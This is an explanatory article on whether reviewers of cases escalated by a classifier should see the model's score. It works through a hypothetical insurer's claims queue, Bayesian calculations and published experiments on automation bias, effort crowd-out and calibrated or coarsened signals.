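# Showing or hiding model scores from people who review escalated cases

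## How a case reaches a reviewer, and what the reviewer can be shown

Many organisations let a statistical model make routine yes-or-no decisions and send uncertain cases to people. An insurer may do this with claims, a hospital with X-rays, and a conservation project with photographs from automatic cameras. Computer scientists study this arrangement as selective prediction, learning to defer, or classification with a reject option, and its theory goes back to a 1970 paper by C. Chow on when a classifier should leave a case undecided. The reviewer decides each uncertain case at a screen, and the screen's designer has to choose whether to show the model's output.

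### From 10,000 claims to 1,500

A hypothetical travel insurer receives 10,000 claims in a month and must decide whether each one is valid under the policy. A model gives each claim a *model score*, a number between 0 and 1 that the insurer reads as the probability that the claim is valid. The insurer automatically pays the 6,000 claims that score above 0.65 and automatically refuses the 2,500 that score below 0.35. The other 1,500 are the *escalated cases*, which go to human reviewers, and the range from 0.35 to 0.65 is the *escalation band*. The model also has a *recommendation* for each escalated case, which is the answer it would give if no person stepped in. It recommends "valid" if the score is above 0.5 and "invalid" if the score is below 0.5.

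One of the 1,500 claims comes from a traveller who cancelled a trip because of illness. Her doctor's letter is dated two days after the cancellation. The model gives the claim a score of 0.62.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built the same two-threshold rule for deciding whether photographs from the Serengeti contain an animal. The model decides cases outside the band between the thresholds, and people decide those inside it. Their method searches for the pair of thresholds that makes the whole system most accurate while limiting how many photographs go to people. They settled on a rate of about 1%, or 1,297 of roughly 150,000 photographs. The model was right on 97.8% of photographs outside the band and 57.7% of those inside it. Reviewers therefore see the model's output on the cases where it is least accurate, and its accuracy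 elsewhere is a poor guide to how far to trust it on those cases.

The search used labels that volunteers had supplied earlier without seeing a model's output. It was therefore based on the assumption that people would do equally well in the new workflow, but their performance may depend on what the screen shows them.

Some systems use a single threshold. *GLiDE* (2026), which presents a fast decision model, gives the usual rule, which is to automate a case only if the model's probability for its favoured answer reaches a cut-off. For a yes-or-no question, this is equivalent to the insurer's rule, except perhaps for scores exactly at the cut-offs, because a score of 0.35 for "yes" is a probability of 0.65 for "no". Engineers commonly judge such a rule by its coverage, the share of cases it automates, and its selective risk, the error rate among those cases. The insurer's coverage is 85%.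 Neither figure measures how well people decide the other 1,500 claims. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, makes the related point that a deferral rate doesn't show what happens to the deferred cases.

Whether the 0.62 deserves any weight depends on calibration. A score is *calibrated* when it matches frequencies, so that about 124 of 200 claims scoring 0.62 are valid. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, write this as $\Pr(\omega = 1 \mid \theta) = \theta$, where $\theta$ is the score and $\omega$ equals 1 when the true answer is yes. They consider it a fairly weak requirement, because a designer who has past scores and their true answers can correct a score that runs too high or too low.

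In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into policy topics. Yorke compared eight configurations of the model and flagged any answer with a score below 0.99 for hypothetical review. The configurations were about equally accurate (68.2% to 70.3%), but the share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The score was the highest probability among the valid topic codes at one position in the output. In configurations where the model wrote out its reasoning first, that position could come before the final answer. An uncorrected score like this can still be used to route cases, but it would mislead reviewers if shown to them as a probability.

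### Seven ways to fill the screen

The insurer has seven main options for the traveller's claim, here in rough order of how much each reveals.

| Option | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Blind review | The claim form, the policy and the doctor's letter |
| Escalation notice | The same file, with the line "The model passed this claim to you" |
| Evidence without a verdict | The file, with the policy's illness clause and the date of the letter picked out |
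| Coarse signal | The file, with "likely yes" from a scale of likely no, uncertain and likely yes |
| Recommendation | The file, with "pay" |
| Exact score | The file, with "0.62" |
| Judge-first review | The file alone, then "0.62" once the reviewer has recorded an answer, then a chance to revise it |

A screen can show a reviewer the notice that the model deferred, the model's prediction, both, or neither. Bondi and colleagues used all four versions, and the one with both read "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present". A reviewer who sees only the prediction isn't told that the model was too unsure to decide the case, which they would want to know.

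Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict suits models that can search or summarise. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a pilot in academic publishing in which AI-written reviews of manuscripts gave no numeric score and no recommendation to accept or reject. For the insurer, the equivalent is a model that finds the relevant clause without adding a score or recommendation.

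A *coarse signal* reduces the score to a few levels. Agarwal and colleagues call their three-level version Stoplight, with "Likely False", "Uncertain" and "Likely True" as possible labels. In an escalation queue, the levels have to divide the escalation band itself, say at 0.45 and 0.55, for the traveller's claim to be labelled "likely yes". If "uncertain" covers every score from 0.35 to 0.65, all 1,500 claims get the same label and the reviewer learns no more than from the notice.

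The recommendation has only two values and the coarse signal has three, so placing the recommendation further down the table is debatable. It is there because it always indicates one side or the other. Claims scored 0.51 and 0.64 both appear as "pay", so the reviewer cannot tell that the first score is close to even and the second moderately favors payment.

An exact score makes that difference visible. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, showed clinicians a number from 0 to 100 for each of three possible causes of a patient's breathing failure, on a colour bar running from "unlikely" to "likely". In one arm of the experiment, they replaced some of the numbers with the notice "the model defers to you", so one screen could show an exact score for pneumonia and only the notice for heart failure.

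*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asked 136 US clinicians what they would want to see when an AI system for prescribing drugs escalates a case. The choices included the clinical data alone and a summary giving a confidence value for each competing option. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to pay, that kind of summary ("pay 0.62, refuse 0.38") shows the exact score in a different layout, though it looks more even-handed than a single number.

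LaRocco and colleagues also argue that the display should depend on why the model is unsure. The traveller's claim is ambiguous in itself, since a late letter is compatible with both a real illness and an invented one. They call this aleatoric uncertainty. A claim for a racing pigeon lost in transit might also score 0.62, but only because the training data contained nothing like it, which they call epistemic uncertainty. They would show competing options for the traveller's claim and no recommendation for the pigeon claim, because the model has no validated basis for one. This rule is attractive, but it requires a system that can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, which is impossible from the score alone.

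In judge-first review, reviewers see all of the model's output, but only after recording their own judgment. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes one version. Participants looked at a radiograph, marked features such as narrowed joint spaces, gave a yes-or-no diagnosis and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. The screen then displayed the model's prediction, its confidence score and a heatmap laid over the image. Participants could look again before submitting a final diagnosis and a second confidence rating. The procedure records both answers for every case, so anyone checking later can see which judgments changed after the model's output appeared.

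### How a hidden score leaks out

Blind review is harder to arrange than the table suggests. Bondi and colleagues showed their participants only photographs that the system had deferred, but didn't tell them so, and the on-screen messages were the only hint. An insurer's staff would work out within a week that they were seeing only deferred claims, because the easy ones would never arrive. A reviewer who knew the thresholds would also know that every claim in the queue scored between 0.35 and 0.65. Blind review in a dedicated queue is therefore equivalent to telling reviewers that every claim was escalated. The insurer could make escalation less obvious by mixing in some claims that scored outside that range, but reviewing them would take extra time.

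The software can also reveal the model's assessment. If the queue runs from the lowest score to the highest, a reviewer who opens the traveller's claim near the bottom can guess that its score is high without seeing the number. A red-to-green colour code reveals as much. Highlighting is a subtler cue. If the system marks the clause that covers illness but not the awkward date on the letter, the reviewer can infer that the model's answer is "yes". The third option in the table can have the same problem, since choosing which evidence to display can amount to favouring one decision.

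Written comments can also reveal a verdict. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small feasibility study in which four people rated a scientific paper from an AI-written critique, and an AI system compared human critiques with the ratings their writers had given. Both exercises assume that a critique implies a rating even when it states none. The paper does not resolve how to write an AI critique that supports its readers without anchoring them.

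Even the notice that the model has passed on a case may influence the reviewer. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians in the deferral arm had to confirm, before continuing, that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The researchers still thought that some might take a withheld prediction to mean that the disease was absent. A claims reviewer could similarly treat "The model passed this claim to you" as a hint of fraud.

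### The score of one claim and the share of valid claims

Hiding the score of 0.62 is a separate decision from hiding how often escalated claims turn out to be valid. Suppose half of the 1,500 escalated claims are valid, along with 90% of the automatically paid claims and 10% of the automatically refused ones. Then 6,400 of the 10,000 claims, or 64%, are valid. A reviewer who knows roughly how often claims are valid overall, but nothing about the escalated ones, will expect about 64% of her cases to be valid when only 50% are, so she will lean towards paying before she opens a file.

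The insurer can correct this by telling reviewers what share of the claims in the queue are valid, without disclosing anything about individual claims. Agarwal and colleagues define their "no disclosure" policy this way when they combine it with automation: the reviewer learns the average probability among the delegated cases but nothing about the individual case. The average depends on the thresholds. If the insurer lowered the bottom threshold from 0.35 to 0.20, more doubtful claims would enter the queue, the share of valid ones would drop, and reviewers would need the new figure. An experiment that withholds both the score and the share tests a stricter form of hiding than one that withholds only the score.

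### What the output can do to a judgment

*Anchoring* is the tendency to move a judgement closer to a value seen beforehand than that value's reliability warrants. Suppose the reviewer finds that the traveller's letter is a crude forgery. The claim is then very unlikely to be valid, but she has seen the score of 0.62 at the top of the screen and puts the chance at 50%. Some movement towards a calibrated score is reasonable, and researchers disagree about how much of it counts as anchoring.

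In *automation bias*, a reviewer follows the machine's output instead of checking the evidence, so the machine's errors pass into the decision. For example, a reviewer sees "pay" on the screen and approves the claim, and nobody notices that the letter names a different patient.

In *under-response*, by contrast, the reviewer gives the output less weight than its accuracy deserves. Suppose 100 claims each score 0.64, and her own reading leaves her evenly split on each one. If she distrusts the model and refuses them all, she is right about 36 times, when she would have been right about 64 times by paying them all.

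*Effort crowd-out* is the drop in a reviewer's own checking when she can see the model's answer. For example, she skips a call to the doctor's surgery that she would have made if she hadn't seen the model's score of 0.62. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model this mathematically. Their decision maker sees the advice, updates her beliefs, decides how much more evidence is worth gathering, and then acts. Each step is rational for her. The call takes up her time, while a wrong decision mostly harms the insurer or the traveller, so Chen and colleagues judge the quality of the final decision separately from the effort behind it. Unlike automation bias, crowd-out doesn't require her to agree with the model. She can skip the call and refuse the claim anyway, with less evidence than she would otherwise have had.

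These effects can occur together, even in the same reviewer, and they contribute to the two risks that the insurer has to weigh. Showing the score risks undue influence, where a reviewer gets a claim wrong that she would have decided correctly alone. Hiding it risks lost information, where she gets a claim wrong that she would have decided correctly with the score, though how much a score so close to 0.5 can add has to be calculated. If the insurer could put the same 1,500 claims through two equally skilled groups of reviewers, one with the score and one without, it could count the claims of each kind and compare the totals. It would also have to decide whether refusing an ill traveller is a worse mistake than paying a forger.

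## Theory: what a score is worth on an uncertain case

Suppose the insurer's reviewer, working without seeing the scores, decides 70% of escalated claims correctly and is equally accurate on valid and invalid ones. For simple arithmetic, suppose also that half of the 1,500 claims score 0.35 and half score 0.65, and that the scores are calibrated, so half of the claims are valid. Can the scores raise her accuracy above 70%?

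### Weighing the score against her own reading

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 0.65 becomes 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Agarwal and colleagues write the rule for a person who has a calibrated score $x$ and a separate reading $s$ of the same case. For a claim it becomes

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{valid}\mid s,x)}{\Pr(\text{invalid}\mid s,x)}=\frac{x}{1-x}\times\frac{\Pr(s\mid \text{valid})}{\Pr(s\mid \text{invalid})}$$

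The last fraction is how many times more often she reads a claim that way when it is valid than when it is invalid. She reads 70% of valid claims and 30% of invalid ones as valid, so a reading of "valid" multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and a reading of "invalid" divides them by 2.33. The formula holds only if her reading is unrelated to the score among valid claims and, separately, among invalid ones.

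If a claim scores 0.65 and the reviewer also reads it as valid, the odds that it is valid are 1.86 × 2.33, or 4.33, which is a probability of 81%. If she reads it as invalid, the odds are 1.86 / 2.33, or 0.80, and the probability is 44%, so she should refuse the claim despite the score. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a claim that scores 0.35. In every combination, her best answer is the one she would have given without seeing the score, so her accuracy stays at 70%.

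If a score of 0.90 contradicted her reading, she should follow the score, because its odds are 9 and her reading would lower them only to 3.86. If her queue contained only claims scored 0.10 or 0.90, she would be right 90% of the time by following the score, 20 points more than by relying on her reading alone. But the insurer's thresholds keep such claims out of her queue.

The score does change how sure the reviewer should be, which matters if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose refusing a valid claim is twice as bad as paying an invalid one. She should then pay whenever the chance of validity is above one third, so she should pay the claim at 44% instead of refusing it. If each wrong payment counts as 1 and each wrong refusal as 2, her expected loss per 100 claims drops from 45 without the score to about 38 with it. The result that the score adds nothing is therefore about accuracy,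 which counts both mistakes equally.

### Weak readings and copied scores

Few reviewers are equally reliable on every claim. Suppose she is right on 80% of one half of the claims (odds of 4) and 60% of the other half (odds of 1.5), and she knows which half each claim belongs to. A contrary score of 0.65 (odds of about 1.9) should then change her decision only in the half where she is less reliable. If she uses the score only there, her accuracy in that half rises to 65% and her overall accuracy is 72.5%. That is 2.5 points above the 70% she averages without the score, or about 38 more correct decisions on 1,500 claims.

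If the reviewer who is 70% right on everything copies the score in 40% of cases without weighing it, she is right on 70% of the claims she reads and 65% of those where she copies the score. Her overall accuracy drops to 68%, and she makes 30 more mistakes.

Both examples make the score look more useful than it is because they place every claim at the edge of the escalation band. If the scores are spread evenly from 0.35 to 0.65, the model's recommendation is right 57.5% of the time on average, and a third of the scores are strong enough to outweigh even a weak reading. The gain from seeing the score nearly disappears, and reviewers who copy it lose more accuracy.

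| Reviewer | Blind | Scores all 0.35 or 0.65 | Scores spread evenly over the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% right on half, 60% on half, uses the score only where it is stronger | 70% | 72.5% | 70.4% |
| 70% right throughout, copies the score in 40% of cases | 70% | 68% | 65% |
| 70% right throughout, copies every score | 70% | 65% | 57.5% |

Escalation removes the cases on which a score is most informative, which limits how much showing the score can help or hurt reviewers. If the remaining scores are all 0.35 or 0.65, a reviewer who averages 70% alone can gain at most 9 points. She gains that much only if she knows the answer for certain on 40% of claims and guesses on the rest, where the score raises her accuracy from 50% to 65%. If she copies the score on every claim, she loses 5 points, or 12.5 if the scores are spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.65.

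These limits depend on calibration. Suppose the score has drifted and its recommendation is now right on only 45% of escalated claims, while the screen still shows 0.65. The reviewer who copies the recommendation 40% of the time can't see the drift from the screen, and her accuracy falls to 60%.

### Accuracy as a function of the score shown

Agarwal and colleagues have a way to treat these examples as one problem. They define $V(x)$ as the probability that a person decides a case correctly after hearing that the calibrated chance of "yes" is $x$. For the reviewer who is 70% right throughout and uses Bayes' rule correctly, $V(x)$ is the largest of 0.7, $x$ and $1-x$. It stays at 0.7 for scores between 0.3 and 0.7 and rises to 1 as the score approaches 0 or 1.

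The insurer needs only this curve to compare showing the scores with hiding them. If it hides them but tells her that half of the queue is valid, her accuracy is $V(0.5)$. If it shows them, her accuracy is the average of $V(0.35)$ and $V(0.65)$. When the curve is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never runs below it, that average is at least $V(0.5)$, so showing is at least as good as hiding. The same applies to partial disclosure. A label that covers 0.55 and 0.65 in equal numbers is equivalent to telling her 0.60, and with a convex curve she would do at least as well with the two separate numbers.

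A reviewer who uses Bayes' rule correctly and always works equally hard has a convex $V$, because she can ignore any score that doesn't help her. Her $V(x)$ also never drops below the accuracy of following the score. Real reviewers can drop below it, and if they give confident scores too little weight, automating those cases makes the system more accurate. This is a reason to have thresholds besides saving staff time.

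Convexity determines whether showing the score can hurt, but how much it helps depends on how sharply the curve bends within the band. The reviewer who is right 70% of the time throughout the band has a convex curve but gains nothing, because the curve is flat. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a curve from a fact-checking experiment and found it roughly convex and fairly flat over the uncertain scores, so they predicted very little benefit from showing those scores.

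An insurer that hides model scores should also send reviewers claims from a somewhat narrower band of scores. When reviewers see the scores, the best threshold is the score at which the reviewer and the model are equally accurate. When the scores are hidden, a reviewer treats a claim at that threshold like an average claim from the queue and is less accurate than the model, so the model should decide it.

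### When the score changes how hard she works

When the reviewer's effort can vary, $V$ need not be convex. Suppose the reviewer who is 70% right throughout can phone the doctor's surgery, which always settles the question, but she calls only if this raises her chance of being right by at least 25 points. Without the score, she is 70% sure of every answer. A call raises that chance by 30 points, so she always calls and gets every claim right.

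If she is now shown a score of 0.35 or 0.65 on each claim, the score agrees with her reading on 56% of claims. When they agree, she is 81% sure, so a call would raise her accuracy by only 19 points and she skips it. When they disagree, she is 56% sure, so a call would raise her accuracy by 44 points and she makes it. Her overall accuracy falls to 89.5%.

If she finds the call more of a nuisance and makes it only when it would raise her chance of being right by at least 35 points, showing her the score raises accuracy instead of lowering it. Without the score, she never calls and is right 70% of the time. With it, she calls whenever it contradicts her and reaches the same 89.5%. A score too weak to change any answer directly can therefore lower accuracy by 10 points or raise it by almost 20, depending on how it redirects her effort. These sizes assume that a call always settles the case, and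 a less conclusive check would shrink both effects.

In the first version, $V(0.5)$ is 1 while $V(0.35)$ and $V(0.65)$ are 0.895, so the curve has a hump in the middle and hiding the score is better. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate a similar case, in which strong effort crowd-out makes it best to reveal the extreme scores and pool the moderate ones. In an escalation system, the model has already decided the cases with extreme scores, so this policy comes close to blind review. They also illustrate the reverse case, in which people neglect the most confident scores in particular and the designer should pool those instead. That case matters less here because the model decides the most confident cases itself.

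They interpret a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua as evidence that the hump can occur, because participants were more accurate overall when the AI signal was less precise. In their own fact-checking experiment, participants reduced their effort mainly on statements with confident scores. If claims reviewers behave the same way, crowd-out should be milder in the escalation band than in a system that shows people every case.

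### What the curve leaves out

All of this assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the message discloses. Agarwal and colleagues split this assumption into two parts. The first excludes framing effects, so "0.62" and a phrase that conveys the same probability must produce equally good decisions. The second requires that only the average probability matters, so telling a person that the score is exactly 0.7 must lead to decisions as good as telling them it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9.

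The assumption can hold even if reviewers err by giving the score too much or too little weight, or by working less when it is near 0 or 1, as long as these responses depend only on the probability they are given.

It usually fails when the person and the model rely on the same information. The extreme case is a reviewer whose private judgement always matches the score. If she hears that the score is 0.5, her own judgement is also 0.5 and she can only guess. If she hears that it is either 0 or 1 with equal chance, she already knows which from her own judgement, so she is always right. The average score is 0.5 in both cases, but she does better in the second, so a single value of $V(0.5)$ cannot describe both.

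A mild version of this problem probably affects any queue. When Agarwal and colleagues told participants only the overall share of true statements, accuracy was 1.6 points higher than $V$ had predicted, probably because the statements the model was confident about were also a little easier for people. In a claims queue, claims with scores near 0.5 would then tend to be harder for the reviewer too.

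### Evidence that both have already used

The reviewer and the model may both go by how professional a doctor's letter looks. Suppose the odds that a claim is valid start out even, and a professional letter multiplies them by 1.86. If the model has nothing else to go on, its score is 0.65. The reviewer also notices the late date, which divides the odds by 2.5. Her odds are 1.86 / 2.5, or 0.74, so she should refuse the claim. If she treats the score as a second opinion and multiplies by 1.86 again, she counts the letter twice, gets odds of 1.38, and pays.

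Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of showing a person the model's output into the value it would add to what she already knows if she used it perfectly, and a penalty for using it imperfectly. When the penalty is larger than the value, she does better without the model.

The overlap coefficient measures shared evidence as the fraction of the model's evidence that the person already has. When it is below one half, help from the model is always better than none, even for a person who ignores the overlap completely. When it is above one half, a weak model makes that person's judgments worse because she counts the shared evidence twice, and only a strong enough model makes up for this.

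Their formulas show how small the available gain can be. The formulas describe each source of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, and measure the result by squared error. Suppose the background knowledge and the reviewer's own evidence each have a precision of 1, the model has a precision of 0.5, and the overlap is 0.75. The reviewer's expected squared error is 0.50 alone and 0.49 if she uses the model perfectly, but 0.52 if she treats it as independent. At an overlap of 0.25, her error falls to 0.44 even if she treats the model as independent.

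The cutoff of one half doesn't apply exactly to claims. Amin and colleagues study a person who estimates a quantity, and their weak model is weak on every case, whereas the insurer's model is strong overall but unsure about the cases in this queue. The direction of the effect should still be the same, because a middling score adds so little that even slight double counting can make its contribution negative.

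A model that draws on different evidence can be worth more than its score suggests. In one of their examples, a disease affects one patient in a thousand, and a doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases with a false-positive rate of 1%. A positive result from either one alone implies only a 6.5% chance of disease, but two independent positives imply 83.1%. This is a problem for escalation by score, because a rule that automatically clears every patient below 35% would clear those flagged only by the model, and the doctor would never assess them.

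### Why calibration does not guarantee a gain

Even a reviewer who knows exactly how reliable she and the model are can go wrong when she combines her judgment with the model's scores. In the earlier example, she followed the score on the half of the claims where her own reading was weak, and reached 72.5% accuracy overall. This assumed the model was 65% accurate on those claims. Suppose instead it is right on 45% of them and on 85% of the half she reads well. Its scores are still calibrated over the whole queue, because 45% and 85% average 65%. But the same policy now gives her 80% on the half she reads well and 45% on the other, or 62.5% overall, which is worse than either she or the model would do alone.

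*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this danger is general. The theorem covers fixed rules that combine several parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no, such as averaging them or following the most confident party. Any such rule that doesn't in effect always defer to the same party will, in some settings, be less accurate than the least accurate party. The one exception is that a rule can safely follow a party that gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because a calibrated party is always right when it is certain.

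The exception is of limited use in an escalation queue, because the model is never certain there. It can apply only when the reviewer is certain, for example when she finds proof that a letter is forged. The theorem shows that a calibration check can't rule out a loss from looking at a score, but it is about worst cases, so it doesn't show that reviewers usually lose. Peng and colleagues note that combining two parties' predictions can be made safe if the predictions are independent, or if someone has data on how they behave together. To get that data, the insurer would need to keep past claims with the reviewer's unaided answer, the score and the truth, and check how often the model is right on the claims she finds hard.

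### The case for fewer levels

If people misuse an exact score, a less exact one might serve them better. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) prove that the exact score is best for a person who uses Bayes' rule correctly. They also prove that for a biased person whose own reading the designer knows, the best message has only two levels and is better than the exact score.

Suppose a reviewer reads a claim as invalid, and her reading is 60% reliable. She should follow the model's score only when it is above 0.60, but she trusts the model too much and follows it from 0.55. The insurer can instead show her only whether the score is above or below 0.60. If scores are spread evenly over the band, those below 0.60 average 0.475, which is under her 0.55 threshold, so she keeps her own reading. Her accuracy on claims scored between 0.55 and 0.60 then rises from 57.5% to 60%. Hiding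 the exact score helps because it groups the scores that would mislead her with lower scores that she would not follow.

The opposite bias is harder to correct inside the band. Suppose she trusts the model too little and defers to it only when the score is above 0.62. Scores covered by the message "0.60 or above" average 0.625, which is just enough to persuade her, and her accuracy on claims between 0.60 and 0.62 rises from 60% to 61%. If she deferred only above 0.70, no truthful message about a score in the band could persuade her, because the insurer has already paid the claims whose higher scores would have raised the average. Agarwal and colleagues consider exaggerating the score to offset this under-response, but they expect the benefit to fade as people learn that the numbers are wrong.

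The insurer rarely knows how a reviewer reads a claim before she decides it, and the best cut-off depends on that reading. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that in this more realistic case, the best single cut-off is approximately the one a Bayesian would use with the score alone, which is 0.5 when both mistakes are equally bad. The two-level message is then the recommendation, "pay" or "refuse". The approximation requires that moving the cut-off slightly wouldn't change much who follows the message, and that the people who follow it have typical readings. The result only compares two-level messages with each other. Dreyfuss and Hoong say it is an empirical question whether the best of them beats the exact score when the designer doesn't know the reading.

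In an escalation band, coarsening also discards some of the little information that remains. With evenly spread scores, "pay" means 0.575 on average, which is too weak to overrule even a 60% reading. On a three-level scale with cuts at 0.45 and 0.55, "likely yes" means 0.60 on average, which only ties with that reading. The exact number would let the reviewer act on scores between 0.60 and 0.65. A coarse signal can therefore help only by correcting a bias in how she uses the number, and the gains from that correction are also limited within the band.

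The two groups of economists recommend different screens partly because they start from different assumptions. Dreyfuss and Hoong allow the person's reading and the score to overlap, and mainly require that a higher score never makes her think "yes" less likely. In the experiment where their two-level signal beat the exact score, the loan specialists had no useful information that the model lacked. Full automation would be the most accurate policy there, if the law and the lender allowed it. An insurer that escalates claims expects its reviewers to know something the model doesn't, and some of that knowledge may be lost each time a reviewer gives up her own reading because of a coarse message.

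## Experiments that showed or hid the model's output on uncertain cases

Based on the calculation for the insurer's queue, showing a score should change accuracy by a few percentage points at most, unless it changes how hard reviewers work. Most experiments on AI advice can't test this because their participants judge every kind of case, including those a model would decide alone. The experiments below come closer to testing it, and their results are mixed on whether showing the model's output helps.

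### Hard photographs, with and without a prediction

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 paid participants through the online service Prolific. Each person looked at 80 photographs that the model had deferred and rated how sure they were that an animal was present. They saw 20 with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both. The researchers assigned the photographs to these four conditions at random, so a difference in accuracy between conditions should come from the message.

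| | No prediction | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Notice that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The two approximate figures come from the published averages. Showing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% (p = 0.003; chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 times in 1,000). Showing the notice raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%.

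The bottom row more closely matches a real queue, where reviewers know that the model has deferred every case. There, participants scored about 3 points lower when the prediction was added. The top row puts the prediction at a slight disadvantage because the researchers had told participants that the model defers some photographs, so a prediction without a deferral notice could look like a confident one.

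Bondi and colleagues think the notice helped, even though it contained no information about the animal, because participants took it as a sign of a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. They suggest that later studies record timings to check this. Participants may also have relaxed on the photographs without a notice, which were just as hard. Part of the 3.5-point gap between 58.4% and 61.9% would then be due to carelessness on those photographs. An insurer that puts "The model passed this claim to you" on all 1,500 claims has no unmarked claims for its reviewers to neglect, and they may stop noticing the line after a few days. I would be surprised if the insurer saw the whole 3.5-point gain.

 

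Two conservation experts who work with the Serengeti photographs took the same survey, and both did better with the notice. The other effects differed between them, and two people are too few to show how experts in general would respond.

### How accurate a model must be before its label helps

The cost of a prediction depends on how often it is wrong. When the notice was absent, showing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model had classified correctly. On those it had classified wrongly, accuracy fell by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. If the model is right on a share $a$ of the photographs, the gains and losses cancel when

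$$5.1a = 8.7(1-a), \qquad a = \frac{8.7}{13.8} \approx 0.63$$

The model would therefore have to be right on about 63% of deferred photographs for showing its prediction alone to help. Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 photographs so that the model was right on exactly half, but it was right on 57.7% of all the deferred photographs in the test set. At that accuracy, the expected loss is 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 at an even split. The experiment therefore overstates the harm, though showing the prediction alone would probably still do some harm in practice. The 63% figure is rough. If either effect were off by one point, the break-even accuracy could be anywhere from 59% to 68%.

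Wrong predictions lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it because people and the model tended to fail on the same photographs. Without a prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model had right and 50.5% of those it had wrong. A correct prediction could therefore fix only the remaining 33.7% of answers, while a wrong one could change 50.5% from right to wrong. The gain of 5.1 points is 15% of the answers that could be fixed, and the loss of 8.7 points is 17% of those that could be made wrong. Participants apparently switched to the model's answer at nearly the same rate whether it was right or wrong.

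This leads to a simple rule. Let $h_R$ be a reviewer's unaided accuracy on the cases the model gets right, $h_W$ her accuracy on those it gets wrong, and $h$ her accuracy on the whole queue. If she switches to the model's answer in a share $c$ of the cases where she would have disagreed with it, her accuracy changes by

$$c\,[a(1-h_R)-(1-a)h_W] = c\,(a-h)$$

A reviewer who sees only the model's label and follows it at a fixed rate gains only if the model is more accurate than she is on the cases in her queue. If the escalation thresholds are well chosen, the model is less accurate than she is on those cases, so the label must make her less accurate. To benefit, she needs some way to tell when the model is likely to be right.

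Participants did have their own confidence as such a guide. Showing the prediction raised agreement with the model by 11.6 percentage points where they were less sure and by 4.5 points where they were more sure. Relying on the model when unsure works only if the model remains accurate on the cases people find hard, but it had trouble with the Serengeti photographs that people also found hard.

The set-up may also have encouraged too much trust. The model was right on nine of the ten practice photographs, but only half the time after that. Participants received a flat £7 for 20 to 30 minutes' work, so they earned nothing extra for checking a photograph more carefully.

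### A calibrated score on doubtful statements

Agarwal and colleagues showed participants a calibrated probability instead of a bare label and explained what it meant. Participants decided whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and 65.4% of the statements were. The probabilities came from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. Participants could search the web, and they saw the correct answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification and entered a $20 lottery in which accurate probabilities improved their chances.

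In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the model's score. Their answers gave the curve $V(x)$, a person's accuracy at each score. At a score of 0.5, where the model can only guess, they were right 62% of the time. They were more accurate than the model on statements scoring between about 0.33 and 0.69, and outside that range they would have done better to copy it.

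The second stage, in September 2024, tested five policies on 2,000 new participants. Each person judged eight statements under each policy. In two of the policies, the model decided the high-confidence cases and people decided the rest.

| | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides confident cases | 74.9% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case | 72.3% | 68.9% |

The top row is the relevant one for an escalation system, and its difference of 0.2 points could easily be chance (p = 0.44). However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing the score. People received statements scoring from 0.33 to 0.69 when the score was visible, but only those from 0.40 to 0.67 when it was hidden, because the best thresholds are then closer together. People who saw no individual scores still learned that 57% of the statements in their queue were true.

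The figures also cover the whole system, including statements that no person saw. With scores shown, the model passed about 45% of statements to people, so a one-point improvement on those would raise the system's accuracy by less than half a point. Judging from the p-value, the results are compatible with a difference in system accuracy of roughly −0.3 to +0.7 points. If both policies had delegated the same statements, a difference of +0.7 would correspond to a gain of about 1.5 points on those statements. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from showing the score, but not a small one.

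The policies in which people decided everything allow a more direct comparison. On statements scoring between 0.40 and 0.68, participants who saw no score were right 64% of the time. Under another policy, participants saw only the average score for this group of statements, 0.57. The first-stage curve predicted that they would also be right 64% of the time, and their results matched. Showing the group's average score raised accuracy from 61% to 73% on the lower-scoring statements and from 74% to 78% on the higher-scoring ones. The 3.4-point benefit in the table's bottom row therefore came from cases where the model was confident, which an escalation system would have decided automatically.

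Showing the score had little effect on participants' effort in the uncertain range, from 0.25 to 0.75. They used outside sources on 2.9 percentage points fewer statements and spent about one second less on each, though the time difference could be due to chance. Above 0.75, the reductions were 10.6 points and seven seconds. The researchers found no loss in the quality of people's own judgments in the uncertain range. A visible score could still stop a reviewer from phoning the surgery, as in the example, but nothing like that happened in this experiment.

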